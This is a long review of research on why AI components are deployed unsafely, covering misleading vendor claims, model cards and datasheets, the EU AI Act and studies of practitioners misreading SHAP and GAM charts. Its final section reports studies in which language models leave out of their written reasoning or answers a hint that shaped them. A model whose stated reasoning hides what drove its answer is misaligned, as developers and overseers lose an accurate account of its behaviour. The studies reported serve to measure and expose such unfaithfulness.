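Some teams know about a danger but can't afford to deal with it. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different defects, so a rich company may train several versions and keep the best. In Hopkins and Booth's study, only the most technology-focused company did this. A startup that analysed videos of dogs said it couldn't afford to. Retraining sometimes made its model worse in ways the team couldn't predict, so the team added new kinds of data only when users' needs required it, which could leave the model weak on unusual dogs for longer.

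Deadlines have a similar effect. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, a 2021 study based on interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, reports that some teams deployed poor models because they had run out of time. Some of the agent developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed also lacked the time or money to improve their security.

A healthcare startup in Hopkins and Booth's study shows that understanding a model's confidence scores isn't enough to ensure a safe deployment. The startup taught its customers that the scores were not probabilities and that 100% did not mean certainty. Yet its chief operating officer considered the model's blind spots "low risk", because a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. The officer also thought that taking training and test images from the same devices protected the company from blind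 spots. Using the same devices helps only if the patients and conditions in those images resemble those the product will be used on.

Mistaken beliefs are hard to separate from shortages of money or time as causes of unsafe deployments. A company that can't afford to test its threshold may go on believing that the threshold works. In Ben Amor and colleagues' survey, practitioners blamed service misuse on poor understanding more often than on tight deadlines, but a developer who had no time to read the manual could reasonably have chosen either.

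### What vendors tell their customers

A buyer can also reason correctly from a vendor's false claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-generated text as 98% accurate. According to a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. At that accuracy, it would make about 47 mistakes in every 100 such texts, rather than the two a customer would expect from the advertisement.

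The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while claiming to have also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A customer checking blog posts would have had no reason to suspect a mismatch with the training data. The settlement bars Workado from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence. CyberScoop reports that the company did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

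The FTC took similar action against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software. It alleged that the company lacked evidence for its claims that the software had zero gender or racial bias and that a photo or video couldn't fool it. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. An integrator who believed the claim about photos and videos might see no need for a guard at the door.

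These cases show where a false belief could come from, but not that any customer deployed a product unsafely because of one. Workado marketed its detector to consumers, so its customers were not necessarily practitioners. The settlement requires Workado to email eligible customers about the order, so researchers could compare how customers used the detector before and after the email. This would be a better test, though some customers might stop using the detector because they were angry at the company, not because they understood its accuracy better.

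### Knowledge lost between teams

In many organisations, the person who understands the component doesn't make the decision. One participant in the *Collaboration Challenges* study, who worked on a product's model, recalled a project manager who wanted to claim that the product had no false positives. The participant knew this was impossible. Some model teams, in turn, received data and an accuracy target without learning what the product was for.

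Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, traced this problem to the way software teams usually divide their work. Designers specify what users will see and engineers build it, and neither group needs to know the details of the other's work. This is normally useful, but a designer who doesn't know how often an AI component fails can't plan what the screen should show when it does. A research scientist, one of 21 professionals interviewed for the study, said designers sometimes trusted the algorithm too little and at other times far too much.

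Some teams worked around the problem with what Subramonyam and colleagues call leaky abstractions, which are sketches, examples or data that deliberately expose details one team would normally hide from another. At one small company, staff read the raw output of an outside AI service and wrote their own labels for users. The researchers found such practices in successful teams, but they can't tell from interviews whether the practices caused the success, since teams that already cooperate well may also share more.

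The gap is wider when the teams work for different companies. In *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering* (Wolf and Paine, 2020), a developer says his team "really had to dig around" to learn what a model trained elsewhere could do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that when something goes wrong, each company can blame another, and poor records make the fault hard to trace.

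A product can be unsafe even if nobody involved holds a false belief. Suppose the vendor of the face matcher knows that it makes more mistakes on blurred pictures, the installer knows that the doorway camera takes blurred pictures, and the landlord knows that Mr Novak's brother often visits. None of them knows enough to see that the lock may open for the brother. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the parts they controlled. If responsibility is divided this way, there may be no one responsible for combining the three facts.

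### Knowing the risk and going ahead

Some people understand a rule and break it anyway. According to Jason Killinger's lawsuit, the officer who arrested him in Reno did so. In the Kentucky case, police policy already described matches as only leads.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, found a similar gap among staff at security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. They interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about language models. The participants recommended several safeguards that few or none of them used:

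| Safeguard | Support among participants | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation, to reduce invented answers | Nearly all mentioned it | One participant reported using it |
| Fine-tuning a model for security work | Proposed as a remedy | None had done it |
| Running models on the organisation's own computers, to prevent leaks | Almost all thought it would work | 19 reported using commercial cloud services at work |

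Participants rated over-reliance on the models as the most serious of five risks, yet a few admitted that they didn't always check the output, which they blamed on time pressure, tiredness and habit. Many felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology. At one organisation, employees got around the data rules by sending material to their private email accounts and pasting it into ChatGPT.

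This is good evidence that recognising a risk isn't enough to make people act on it, though some participants didn't act because they lacked the data or expertise to fine-tune a model. Thurner and colleagues relied on self-reports, and participants may have exaggerated how carefully they checked the output. If so, the gap between what they knew and what they did is wider than the study found.

Mistaken beliefs may also have played a part. One engineer used language models daily but admitted not fully understanding them. Participants may have expected too much of retrieval, since the legal research tools Magesh and colleagues tested used it and still hallucinated. A centre that finally installed its preferred safeguard could become less careful without becoming much safer.

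### Leveson's account of accidents

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, offers a way to connect a person's belief with the organisation around it. She treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process according to a model of the process's current state, and feedback from the process keeps that model up to date. When the controller is a person, the model is a mental model.

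An accident can happen when a controller's model of a process is wrong. The model may have been wrong from the start because of poor training, or it may have become wrong because feedback was incorrect, late or missing. Accidents can also happen when the model is right, for example if the controller makes a bad decision or the equipment fails.

Leveson applies this account to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that the catalyst and the ethylbenzene could not react. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat.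 A protection system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

She divides the causes of accidents into three levels. The table applies them to Moerdijk and to the imagined accident at Mr Novak's door.

| Level | Moerdijk | The doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The reactor exploded | A stranger got in |
| Conditions that led to them | Operators added heat, and sensors missed the hotspots | The lock opened at 0.90, and the guard trusted the score |
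| Systemic causes | Nobody retested the catalyst after it changed | Nobody had the job of testing the threshold on that camera |

The accident required both the operators' mistaken belief and the lack of any procedure that would have corrected it. Other Shell plants had already had similar incidents with the changed catalyst, though none led to an explosion. Similarly, an integrator's belief about a face matcher's threshold may become wrong when the vendor updates the matcher, and she will learn this only if somebody checks the results and tells her. Leveson recommends monitoring the assumptions behind a design, so that a change in the catalyst or the matcher prompts a new test.

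Even the Moerdijk accident doesn't meet the full causal test. The official report doesn't explain why the designers left out an emergency stop for the startup phase, and Leveson notes that investigators could have asked them. Her account could also fit almost any accident. It helps investigators find causes at every level, but they can't use it to measure how much a false belief contributed compared with a missing sensor.

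### Which failures each explanation fits

Mistaken belief explains an error most convincingly when the developer gains nothing from the error. In one application that Wan and colleagues examined, the developers overpaid heavily to have short audio clips processed. Pressure to save money can't explain that. A developer also saves nothing by reading the "Confidence" field of a face comparison instead of "Similarity". Haste might explain why nobody noticed these mistakes, but a developer who knew the difference could have avoided either one with little effort.

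The case for organisational causes is strongest when people can describe the danger and go ahead anyway, as the security staff did. Correcting their beliefs would not give them more time or remove the pressure from competitors. Mistaken beliefs could still play a part, because managers set the priorities and may underestimate the chance of a serious error. But a manager can also estimate the risk correctly and accept it because somebody else will bear the harm.

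The success of a technical fix doesn't show whether a mistaken belief caused the unsafe deployment. Replit's separation of test and production databases equally protects customers who trust written instructions too much and customers who know better but are careless.

| Kind of misdeployment | Better explanation |
|---|---|
| Calling the wrong service or reading the wrong field | Mistaken belief, especially if the right choice costs no more |
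| Keeping a threshold after the component or camera changes | Both: an outdated belief and no procedure for checking it |
| Trusting an accuracy figure from an advertisement | A mistaken belief that the vendor created |
| Leaving out a safeguard that the team itself recommends | Time, money, lack of expertise or competition |
| Combining parts that work separately but are unsafe together | Poor handoffs between teams or companies |
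| Acting on a face match against a known policy | Disregard for the rule, or weak enforcement |
| Using a chatbot's verdicts to support a decision already made | The decision-maker's goals |

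## Whether documentation corrects mistaken beliefs

A clear sentence in a manual might stop a developer from using the "Confidence" field instead of "Similarity". But it helps only if somebody writes it and the developer reads it, understands it, and builds the product differently as a result.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose 40% of documents state the limit that matters, half of integrators open the document, 60% of those understand the limit, and half of those act on it. Then only 6% of integrators would end up with a safer product. Researchers have studied the first step far more than the others. They have counted millions of documents but tested them on only a few hundred people, and none of the studies described here followed a reader through to deployment.

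### What model cards and datasheets contain

A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) lists its nine sections. Each section could correct a different mistaken belief.

| Section of a model card | A mistaken belief it could correct |
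|---|---|
| Model details, such as version and date | This is the same model we tested last year |
| Intended use, including uses to avoid | A whole-image labeller can list everything in a fridge |
| Factors that affect performance, such as people, equipment and surroundings | A threshold that works on office selfies will work on a doorway camera |
| Metrics | "99.8% accurate" means that 99.8% of the names are right |
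| Evaluation data | A test with equal numbers of weapons and harmless scenes predicts the alerts in a school |
| Training data | A detector trained on academic writing will work on blog posts |
| Quantitative analyses, with results for each group | The error rate is the same for everyone |
| Ethical considerations | The developer has already dealt with every foreseeable risk |
| Caveats and recommendations | A similarity score is the probability of a match |

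The last row is optimistic, because none of the card's nine sections is specifically for explaining the number the model returns. A developer could fill in the whole card without saying what an output of 0.93 means.

A datasheet describes a dataset's motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The composition section could correct the belief that the people in the data resemble the product's users. The uses section includes a question about whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the data.

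A good model card gives limits that an integrator can check. Bhat and colleagues praise Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in pictures. The card lists conditions in which the model may do badly: objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark lighting. Someone planning a doorway camera could check a sample of its pictures for each of these. Another card describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", and a reader can't tell from that whether the model suits news, reviews or transcribed speech.

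Documentation can also create a false belief, as when AWS tells customers without qualification that a confidence score is a probability.

### How often the limits are missing

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, used a program to look for standard sections in 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. It found a section on training in 74.3% of them and one on limitations in 17.4%. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% of the cards had a limitations section.

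Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents by hand, most of them from developers who had adopted the model card format or published on a site that promotes it. More than half stated what the model was for, but only 32% stated what it was not for. The researchers counted even vague mentions, so the share of documents specific enough to help an integrator is probably lower.

Recent figures on how often documentation covers a model's uses and limitations vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 model cards listed uses to avoid, and that the cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. But *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which examined machine-readable inventories for about 98,000 models,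 found technical limitations in only 16.7% and a safety risk assessment in 9.8%. It found intended uses in none, probably because of a fault in the tool, since people who read model cards often find them.

Part of the variation comes from the choice of models, since an ordinary sample from Hugging Face includes many that hardly anyone uses. The method also matters, because a keyword search will count an empty warning as safety information.

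*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found many such warnings in a study of the 500 most downloaded models with publicly available weights in January 2026. All but two of the models had a card, and 75.2% had safety-related content. But the safety sections often made general statements, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without details of how it was tested or when it had failed. Only 21.2% of the models had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

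Among these 500, more popular models were not better documented. Documentation depended more on the developer, with Meta and Google covering more safety topics than Qwen. An integrator therefore can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has a card that describes its weaknesses.

Documentation for datasets has similar gaps. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets. The documentation was best at explaining how to use the data and very poor at explaining how it was produced. An integrator needs to know how the data was produced to judge whether it resembles her own.

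### Reminding developers what to write

Developers may leave sections out of their documentation because they write it last, if at all. Bhat and colleagues built an add-on called DocML for the notebooks where data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, links to good examples, and points out empty sections before the developer exports the card.

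The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had shared a machine learning model before, and randomly assigned eight of them to use it. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had to choose between two models and complete the card, then build another model and document it. Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity. Nobody in the other group did, although the researchers had told all 16 about the model card format.

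DocML did not help people correct errors. Participants who used it fixed nine of the 24 contradictions in their group's cards, and those who did not use it fixed ten of the 24 in theirs. A longer card can therefore still mislead its readers.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a session of about an hour can't show whether reminders work in everyday development. They also studied only the people writing the cards, so the experiment doesn't show whether an integrator would learn more from the resulting cards.

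### More downloads after adding a card

Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested whether adding a detailed model card affects how often people download a model. They wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, using 92 similar models as a control group.

| Batch | Change with a new card | Change in the control group |
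|---|---|---|
| First, 26 models | +2.2% | +2.4% |
| Second, 16 models | +29.0% | No significant change |

The 29% increase therefore applies to 16 of the 42 models. The average increase across all 42 was about 12%. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday also fell in the three weeks after they uploaded the second batch, so it can't easily explain the difference.

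Even a consistent increase in downloads would show only that more people adopted the models. A model card may attract downloads because it explains how to install the model or makes the model look professionally maintained. Someone can also download a model without reading its card, or read the card and misunderstand it.

A card that corrects a mistaken belief might reduce downloads, so download counts could favor a worse card. Suppose 100 integrators are considering a face matcher, and 30 of them want it for dark doorways, where it works badly. If the card makes this clear, those 30 should look elsewhere, leaving 70 downloads. A reassuring card that omits the problem might get all 100.

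### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, observed people using a document while they worked. She asked 23 people who worked with training data or machine learning, eight of them students, to think aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked for an imaginary client. The client, a chain of jewellery shops, wanted software to detect faces, recognise repeat offenders and identify suspicious behaviour.

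Everyone received a sample of 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet, which acknowledged that the data contained mostly white men and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to publication. After the task, she interviewed everyone, starting with general questions and ending with a direct one about ethical or legal issues.

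| When the participant first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Ten of the 11 people opened the datasheet without encouragement. Three remarked on its length and stopped reading, but came back when they had questions about the data. The person who never opened it was the only one who never mentioned an ethical issue. People may read less during ordinary work, when they have more than one document to read and their screens aren't being recorded.

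The result is weak evidence that datasheets help people notice issues. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still put at least seven of the 11 people who noticed an issue into the datasheet group about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven in that group mentioned their first issue while reading the datasheet, and the other three were looking at the photographs or the client's request.

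Asking people about ethics was also enough to get them to name ethical issues. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had named at least one, so they probably didn't lack the knowledge. Some may have noticed a problem earlier but thought it was irrelevant to the task. For them, a datasheet would have been more of a reminder than a correction.

The datasheet also helped some people think about how the system would perform in a shop. One participant read that each face was in the centre of its picture, and realised that a security camera would not centre faces so consistently. Four people, all of whom had a datasheet, suggested looking for a different dataset. Those suggestions were the closest the experiment came to changing a deployment, although one person without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

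### Analysts who couldn't tell what a model did

People who read a model card may still not understand even its most basic fact. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning or language models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. They showed the analysts the card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

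Almost half of the readers could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way but couldn't say what it would return, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure. The card was awkward to use because developers had adapted the model from a base model, and readers needed that model's card too. But integrators often use adapted models, so they are likely to have the same difficulty.

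The researchers had built an interactive card for the same model. It plainly stated the model's task and possible outputs. People could type in their own sentences, disagree with the model's answers and compare its performance on different groups, with a warning when a group was too small for a reliable comparison. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand.

That preference is weaker evidence than the misunderstandings. Everyone saw the standard card first and then a demonstration of the interactive one, so they knew more about the model by the time they judged the second card. The researchers say the interactive card helped people understand what the model did, but they don't report how many could explain it correctly afterwards.

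Many of the improvements that people liked, such as plainer language and a better layout, need no interactivity, so a developer could quickly add them to an ordinary card. Uses to avoid were harder to convey in either format. One analyst agreed that this information was important but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" A concrete example, such as a threshold that fails on a dark doorway camera, might help more than a general warning against misuse.

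### Newer documents for language models

Researchers have proposed several new kinds of card for language models and the products built on them, but tests of these cards remain small or indirect. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports what it calls preliminary findings from a trial in which 23 developers and academics answered questions about a new format's usability and upkeep.

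*MERCI Cards* (2026) presents a document for tracking a language model through repeated rounds of testing in fields such as law. It concedes that lawyers without technical training can't easily use the card to judge whether a system is ready. There was also no controlled study, so an improvement between rounds might have had nothing to do with the card.

A larger experiment, *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report. The 235 participants, including 65 AI developers and 65 compliance experts, wrote emails recommending or rejecting the system. Developers wrote better-rated emails with the card than with the report, and 58% of them preferred the card. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The experiment suggests that a shorter document helps people explain a decision, but a well-argued email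 can still recommend the wrong system.

*Workflow Cards* (2026) compared how useful different documents were for answering questions about a machine learning project. The original model's card was the least informative on its own. A record of what happened when the team ran its own software did about as well as all the documents together. This makes sense, since a vendor's card can't describe what an integrator later does with the model. For the doorway camera, the integrator would have to record the threshold, the test pictures and the results herself.

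None of these experiments asked a developer to interpret a similarity score or choose a threshold. Researchers could cheaply test whether explaining the score helps. They could randomly give integrators either the usual manual page or one that explains the score, then count how many strangers each integrator's lock admits when tested on the same photographs.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, summarise the duties in Article 53, which has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. Its provider must

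- keep technical documentation of the model
- give usage information to developers who build on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

The information for developers is the most relevant to mistaken beliefs. Under Article 53, it should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers who don't comply.

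Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An integrator who downloads an exempt model may therefore have no right under Article 53 to an explanation of its limits. To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, but the usage information need not include error rates for a doorway camera.

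A specialised face matcher isn't a general-purpose model, so Article 53 doesn't cover it. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include some biometric identification and recruitment tools. Providers will have to give organisations that use these systems information about them, including how to interpret their output. That could directly correct a misreading of a score, but the EU has postponed these duties until 2027 and 2028.

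An integrator who builds a high-risk product on someone else's model is responsible for the finished product. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) warns that the integrator may be unable to get the technical information she needs from the model's provider. The paper describes recruitment systems that rank applicants either by the cosine similarity between a CV and a job description or by a language model's recommendation. A recruiter who sees only a score would need to know which method produced it. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that the integrator's duty regarding the underlying model is largely to rely on the provider's documentation and pass it on. Any gap in that documentation may therefore reach the recruiter too.

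Mojica-Hanke and colleagues came closest to measuring the AI Act's effect when they searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face in September 2026. Only 1,394, or 0.033%, referred to the Act in a relevant way. In 1,129 of these, the reference was mainly a claim of compliance or a statement of who was responsible for it, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. One owner argued that a model was exempt because its training had used too little computing power, mistaking a figure in the Commission's non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the Act.

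The share of models with any card doesn't seem to have risen either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported 67.0%, with a median card length of 238 words, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 66.4% a year later. These figures are a poor test of the law, because most models on the site probably aren't general-purpose and many of the rest may be exempt. A provider can also comply without mentioning the Act, or send its documentation privately to customers. To find out whether the law works, researchers would need to ask integrators what they received and whether they understood it.

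## Whether explanation tools correct mistaken beliefs

Explanation tools try to show why a model gave a particular answer by estimating how much each input contributed to it, whereas a model card only describes the model in general. A bank that believes its loan model depends mainly on applicants' income could use such a tool to discover that their postcodes matter more. But its staff would have to read the tool's charts correctly, and experiments with practitioners suggest that many would misread them.

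### How the tools divide up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular tool for explaining an already trained model. It uses a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. Suppose a model estimates the chance that Maria, who has a degree and works long hours, earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Facts about Maria that the model uses | Estimate |
|---|---|
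| Neither | 20% |
| Degree only | 40% |
| Long hours only | 30% |
| Both | 70% |

Adding the degree first raises the estimate by 20 points, and adding it after the long hours raises it by 40. SHAP averages the two and assigns the degree 30 points. Adding the long hours first raises the estimate by 10 points, and adding them after the degree raises it by 30, so SHAP assigns them 20. The two contributions add up to 50 points, the difference between the estimate with neither feature (20%) and with both (70%).

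A generalised additive model (GAM) needs no separate explanation, because its developer builds it as a sum:

score = starting value + f(education) + g(hours) + h(age)

Each function depends on one input, so a developer can plot it as a curve and see everything the model does with that input. A GAM of this form couldn't reproduce Maria's four estimates, because her degree and long hours together raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

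Charts from both tools often show contributions in log-odds instead of percentage points. On that scale, adding 1 raises an estimate of 20% to about 40%, but an estimate of 90% only to about 96%. A reader who mistakes the number for a probability will misjudge how much an input matters.

Explanations have limits even when people read them correctly. Maria's 30 points mean that the model raised its estimate because of her degree, not that the degree caused her to earn more. The contributions also don't show whether a prediction is right. A perfect explanation of the Kenwood High School alert might have shown that the position of the boy's hand raised the score for "gun", even though he was holding a bag of Doritos. And if the data include Maria's education twice, as a degree and as years of schooling, the tool may split the credit between them and make each look unimportant.

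### Charts that made errors look reasonable

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists could use these charts to find problems in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They built six common problems into a task that used US census data from 1994. For example, they changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a team might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38.

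Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the model with either SHAP or a GAM and answered questions about each of the six problems. They found between two and three on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of suspicion or confusion. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present, but only four questioned the jump at 38. One participant who accepted the jump said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

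The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not simply accepted the charts. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as participants who saw the correct charts.

Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured on charts of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many of those thought the scores were the model's predictions, a mistake like reading a similarity score as the probability of a match. Participants read GAM charts more accurately than SHAP charts, so choosing a better tool can prevent some of these mistakes.

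### Worse answers with ready-made explanations

The 2020 study had no group without explanation tools, so it couldn't show whether the tools helped or hurt. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group and preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked them all the same five multiple-choice questions about a model of the census data. Two groups received fixed charts, two received interactive tools for changing inputs and comparing predictions, and the fifth received no explanation tools.

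| Group | Average time on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive tool | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Google's interactive tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

People with explanations were about 17 percentage points less accurate, which the paper describes as 17% less accurate. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%, and the groups with tools did little better. They weren't choosing at random, though, because some wrong options were tempting. One question showed the contributions to a prediction and asked what the model had predicted. The correct method was to add them up, but one wrong option was based on a single large negative value.

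The interactive tools required more effort and more hints than the fixed charts, without improving accuracy. One participant called Google's tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

The group without ready-made explanations could still get some by writing code to produce charts or by using hints, which included useful code, links and, for at least one question, the chart that other groups saw automatically. Members of this group used about three of the five hints on average. The experiment therefore mainly compares people who received explanations with people who had to look for them. Times in this group also varied widely, so the fivefold difference is only a rough average.

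### Satisficing

Kaur and colleagues attribute their 2024 results to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. They give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Changing one survivor's age from 37 to 70 wouldn't reverse the model's prediction, because the passenger was travelling first class. A data scientist who knows that older passengers were less likely to survive might assume that it would, and won't discover the mistake if they accept the first plausible answer.

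Nobody has time to examine every chart, so it is often sensible to stop once an explanation seems good enough. But a clear chart can make people feel they have understood the model before they have. The group without ready-made charts wrote more code and read more documentation, which may have kept them looking for longer. Writing code may also have taught them something about the model that the charts didn't. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

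Pay may also matter. Every participant received the same $25 gift card, however well they answered. Kaur and colleagues cite a maze-solving study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people over-relied on AI less when good performance paid more and when the explanations were easier. This fits the theory of satisficing, since people have more reason to check an answer when checking is easy and a mistake loses them money.

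### When an accurate mental model isn't enough

The 2024 experiment also tested participants' mental models by asking them to select their tool's capabilities from a list. People with more accurate mental models were just as likely to satisfice. They were less likely to choose the wrong answer that a quick look at the chart suggested, but the correlation was weak (−0.27, or about 7% of the variation). Experience with machine learning didn't prevent satisficing either.

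These results suggest that correcting people's beliefs may not be enough to make deployments safer, but the earlier survey was more encouraging. Participants who read the charts more accurately tended to rate the flawed model as less ready for deployment, and one with only two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties. The studies' results may differ partly because they measured different kinds of knowledge. Someone can know that SHAP explains individual predictions without knowing what its scores mean, just as someone can know that a face matcher compares faces without knowing what a score of 0.93 means.

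Neither study tested how people behave after their mental model is corrected. The 2024 finding is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, so it doesn't show that a correction would fail. It does suggest that a correction should come with a reason for people to use what they know, such as a required test before launch.

### Experts who skimmed and novices who looked closely

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP with the Titanic data. On a ten-question test afterwards, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question, and scores varied so much within each group that the gap could easily be due to chance.

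Novices spent longer than experts on the tutorial and returned to the charts before answering. Experts often studied one chart and skimmed similar ones, relying on their experience. Several experts blamed SHAP for odd patterns that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that SHAP had helped reveal the problem. An expert who makes this mistake may discard the tool and keep the faulty model.

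Novices tended to treat SHAP's charts as the truth. That worked well on questions where careful reading helped, but it could be dangerous with data like the altered census records, where the chart accurately showed something the model should not have learned.

The researchers grouped the 23 participants using a test of AI knowledge and an interview. All were aged between 21 and 30, so the "experts" were not veterans. Naqvi and colleagues had discarded an earlier round of recruits because most knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The 2024 experiment recruited partly through social media and relied on participants' own ratings of their experience, so some may have been less experienced than they claimed.

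All three studies used short sessions with well-known public data, and Harmanpreet Kaur worked on all of them. A team that spends months with its own data might learn to use the charts better, or might get used to skimming them. The studies also used models of tabular data, so they can't show how well explanations work for face matching or image classification.

### Written reasoning taken as an explanation

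Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can read this text without learning about log-odds, and may take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Specialists sometimes read it this way too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the research papers it surveyed explicitly treated chain of thought as a way to interpret a model.

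Reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, unlike the notes ChatGPT wrote after each verdict on the humanities grants, but it can still omit something important. Researchers often test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports this test on 12 open-weight models. A keyword search found the hint acknowledged in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a developer who sees only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgements. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), found that faithfulness varied considerably between model families.

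Zaman and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is false. They found that the hint can still affect the answer through the written reasoning. For example, it might lead the model to try a different calculation, which the model then writes out correctly.

Models' explanations contain useful information about their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do in similar cases, though it didn't test whether people could do the same. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, but one way of prompting made the explanations more like human ones and less faithful. A developer who adjusts a prompt until the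 explanations sound right could therefore make them less faithful.

Researchers don't appear to have tested whether developers misread models' written reasoning, so the best evidence comes from the public. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from models' solutions to simple maths problems and had the models rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 university graduates which of four earlier sentences had affected the later one. The graduates chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither a background in science or technology nor familiarity with this kind of text made a significant difference.

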